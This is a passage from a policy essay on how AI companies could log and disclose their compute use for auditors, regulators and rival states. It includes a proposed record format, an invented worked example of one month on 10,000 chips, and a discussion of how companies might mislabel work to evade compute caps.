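With open categories, a company can add a label whenever it starts a new kind of work, and leave out sensitive fields that do not apply. It can also choose labels to its own advantage. If the law caps capabilities research at 20% of compute and a company uses 24%, the company could comply by moving a sixth of that research into a new category called "product quality", without changing the research itself. A rival that did the same work but labeled it honestly would have to cut its research to comply.

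Fixed categories let an auditor apply one definition to two companies and notice if one of them interprets it more favorably to itself, although someone still has to decide where a borderline experiment belongs. This makes them better for a cap enforced by fines. Open categories are better for a voluntary report meant mainly to find out what kinds of work companies do.

### A small core with a profile for each workload

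A format could combine the two by requiring a few fields for every job and adding a profile, or set of extra fields, for each type of workload. The core might contain:

1. a number for the job, and the numbers of any jobs that started it or whose results it continues
2. the start and end times
3. the type and number of chips, with both reserved and busy GPU-hours
4. the type of computation and, separately, its declared purpose
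5. a hash identifying the model that the job produced or used, if there was one
6. a hash of the full record, which the operator keeps

The pre-training profile would add the number format and a FLOP total. The inference profile would add the five items needed for exact replay, and the experiment profile would point to the code and datasets. A standards body could then revise a profile, or add one for a new kind of workload, without changing the core.

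Scientists who share computers across institutions have used a similar approach. CERN's *Compute Accounting* describes a European project's common record for three software systems. The record's core covers processor time, elapsed time and memory use, and the project planned to extend it to storage. Recording processor time and elapsed time separately would also have satisfied both engineers who disagreed about GPU-hours. But these institutions were cooperating and had much less reason to mislead each other than an AI company under a cap would.

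The purpose field is the most important field in the core and the least reliable. Times and chips are fairly easy to check, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that outsiders can verify now or soon. However, allocation depends on the purpose field, so including that field in the core brings back every dispute about classification. Without it, a log could show how much compute a company used but not what the company used it for.

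Companies could also exploit the profiles by choosing the one with the lightest requirements, such as logging a reinforcement learning job as inference to avoid keeping checkpoints. Links between jobs would help, because a training entry that used the job's rollouts would have to point to the job that produced them. A format also needs a category for work that fits no profile, and a company could hide a lot of work there. One remedy would be to publish the category's size and require an auditor to examine it once it exceeded, say, 5% of GPU-hours.

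Another objection is that it is too early to standardize. Exact replay does not yet work for every kernel, and nobody has tried a training transcript on a frontier model. This is a good reason to postpone the replay and transcript profiles, but a weaker reason to postpone the core, since cloud providers have recorded chips and hours for years.

### One month on 10,000 chips

In this invented example, a company has 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16 bits. A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 7.2 million GPU-hours are available. The company trains one model on 6,000 chips for 600 hours, serves customers on 2,500 chips all month, and runs 2,000 experiments that average 500 GPU-hours each. The remaining 800,000 GPU-hours are idle.

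| Entry | Public | Open to the auditor | Sealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training run | 50% of compute; below 10²⁵ FLOP | Dates, chip type, 16-bit format, 3.6 million GPU-hours, hash of the model | 60 billion active parameters, 14.4 trillion tokens, code, data, checkpoints |
| Customer service | 25% of compute | Dates, chip type, 1.8 million GPU-hours, hash of the model, billing records | 2.6 trillion tokens, prompts, replies, weights, kernels, batch sizes |
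| 2,000 experiments | 15% of compute | One line each: dates, chips, GPU-hours, purpose, the person or agent that started it | Code, datasets, results |
| Idle time | 10% of compute | 800,000 GPU-hours, power readings | – |

The public percentages are rounded to the nearest five points. The auditor has only hashes of the sealed items and can test a random sample of them in a trusted cluster.

The company seals its token counts and the model's size to protect its efficiency figures, which here are 1.44 million tokens per GPU-hour in serving and an MFU of 40% in training. A competitor that knew the size of the cluster and guessed an MFU of 40% to 50% could still estimate the training compute at 5 to 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP (the actual figure is 5.2 × 10²⁴), but it could not work out the size of the model.

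This log can support the claim that half of the cluster's time went to pre-training and a quarter to serving customers. The auditor checks the claim by compute accounting, using power readings to confirm that the chips logged as idle were idle and to help separate training from serving.

The auditor can confirm that the training run used less than 10²⁵ FLOP without learning the company's efficiency. At full speed, 3.6 million GPU-hours come to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the run would have needed an MFU of at least 77% to reach 10²⁵, far above the usual 50% or so. But if the chips can calculate twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, an MFU of 39% would have been enough, so the auditor needs to verify the number format by re-running part of the job. This check covers only the training run, not the synthetic data and other work that the EU's total includes.

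The log can also support the claim that the declared model produced customers' replies. If each request used 6,000 tokens, the service handled 432 million requests. If one record in a thousand were false, a sample of 3,200 replayed in the trusted cluster would almost certainly include at least one false record.

The log can't show that the company trained no other large model that month. If a subsidiary rented another 6,000 chips, they would not appear in this log, and its entries would still pass every test. Ruling that out requires evidence about chips elsewhere, such as sales and cloud billing records.

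The 2,000 experiments take up most of the lines but only 14% of the compute. If 5% of their GPU-hours are listed under the wrong purpose, an auditor who examines 60 experiments, drawn in proportion to GPU-hours, has a 95% chance of including at least one mislabeled experiment. That 5% is 50,000 GPU-hours, or 0.7% of the month's total, so a few dozen careful reviews would be enough for most purposes.

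### What each reader needs

Rounding shares to the nearest five percentage points hides little compute when a company has 10,000 chips, but much more when it has a million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100s. For a company of that size, an error of 2.5 points would be 42,500 H100s. In a month, at an MFU of 40%, those chips could train a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The public can use rounded shares to see whether a company is moving compute towards safety or customers, but not whether it trained a particular model.

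An auditor needs the exact entries, including those that look unimportant, because a company could hide work by leaving entries out. It also needs to read some of the code. This access makes the auditor a more valuable target for thieves than a member of the public or most officials, which is a reason to let it examine sealed records only on the company's premises.

A regulator usually has a narrower question, such as whether a model crossed a threshold. Pistillo and colleagues note that companies can estimate training compute before a run and others can verify it afterwards, so a regulator can act before the run starts. It may need only the total and the auditor's opinion, with the power to demand the underlying entries if the two conflict. But new laws could widen the question. DiMolfetta (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, has proposed that companies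 disclose how they use AI to develop new models. For that, a regulator would need figures on internal inference and on the experiments that agents launched, and a training total would be almost useless.

Rival states need fewer facts but much stronger evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, points out that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether each state can tell if the others are complying. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from Amodo, which builds verification tools, gives three examples of claims a state might want to prove: that certain chips do only inference, that they serve a specific model which has passed certain tests, or that training follows agreed code and data.

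Each of these claims needs only a yes or no answer, so a rival state would have no reason to see the GPU-hours of 2,000 experiments. For a rival, the example log could shrink to a few answers a month. But the rival would have no reason to believe an auditor the company had hired, and the company's own clocks, chip counts and power meters would no longer be good enough evidence for the answers.
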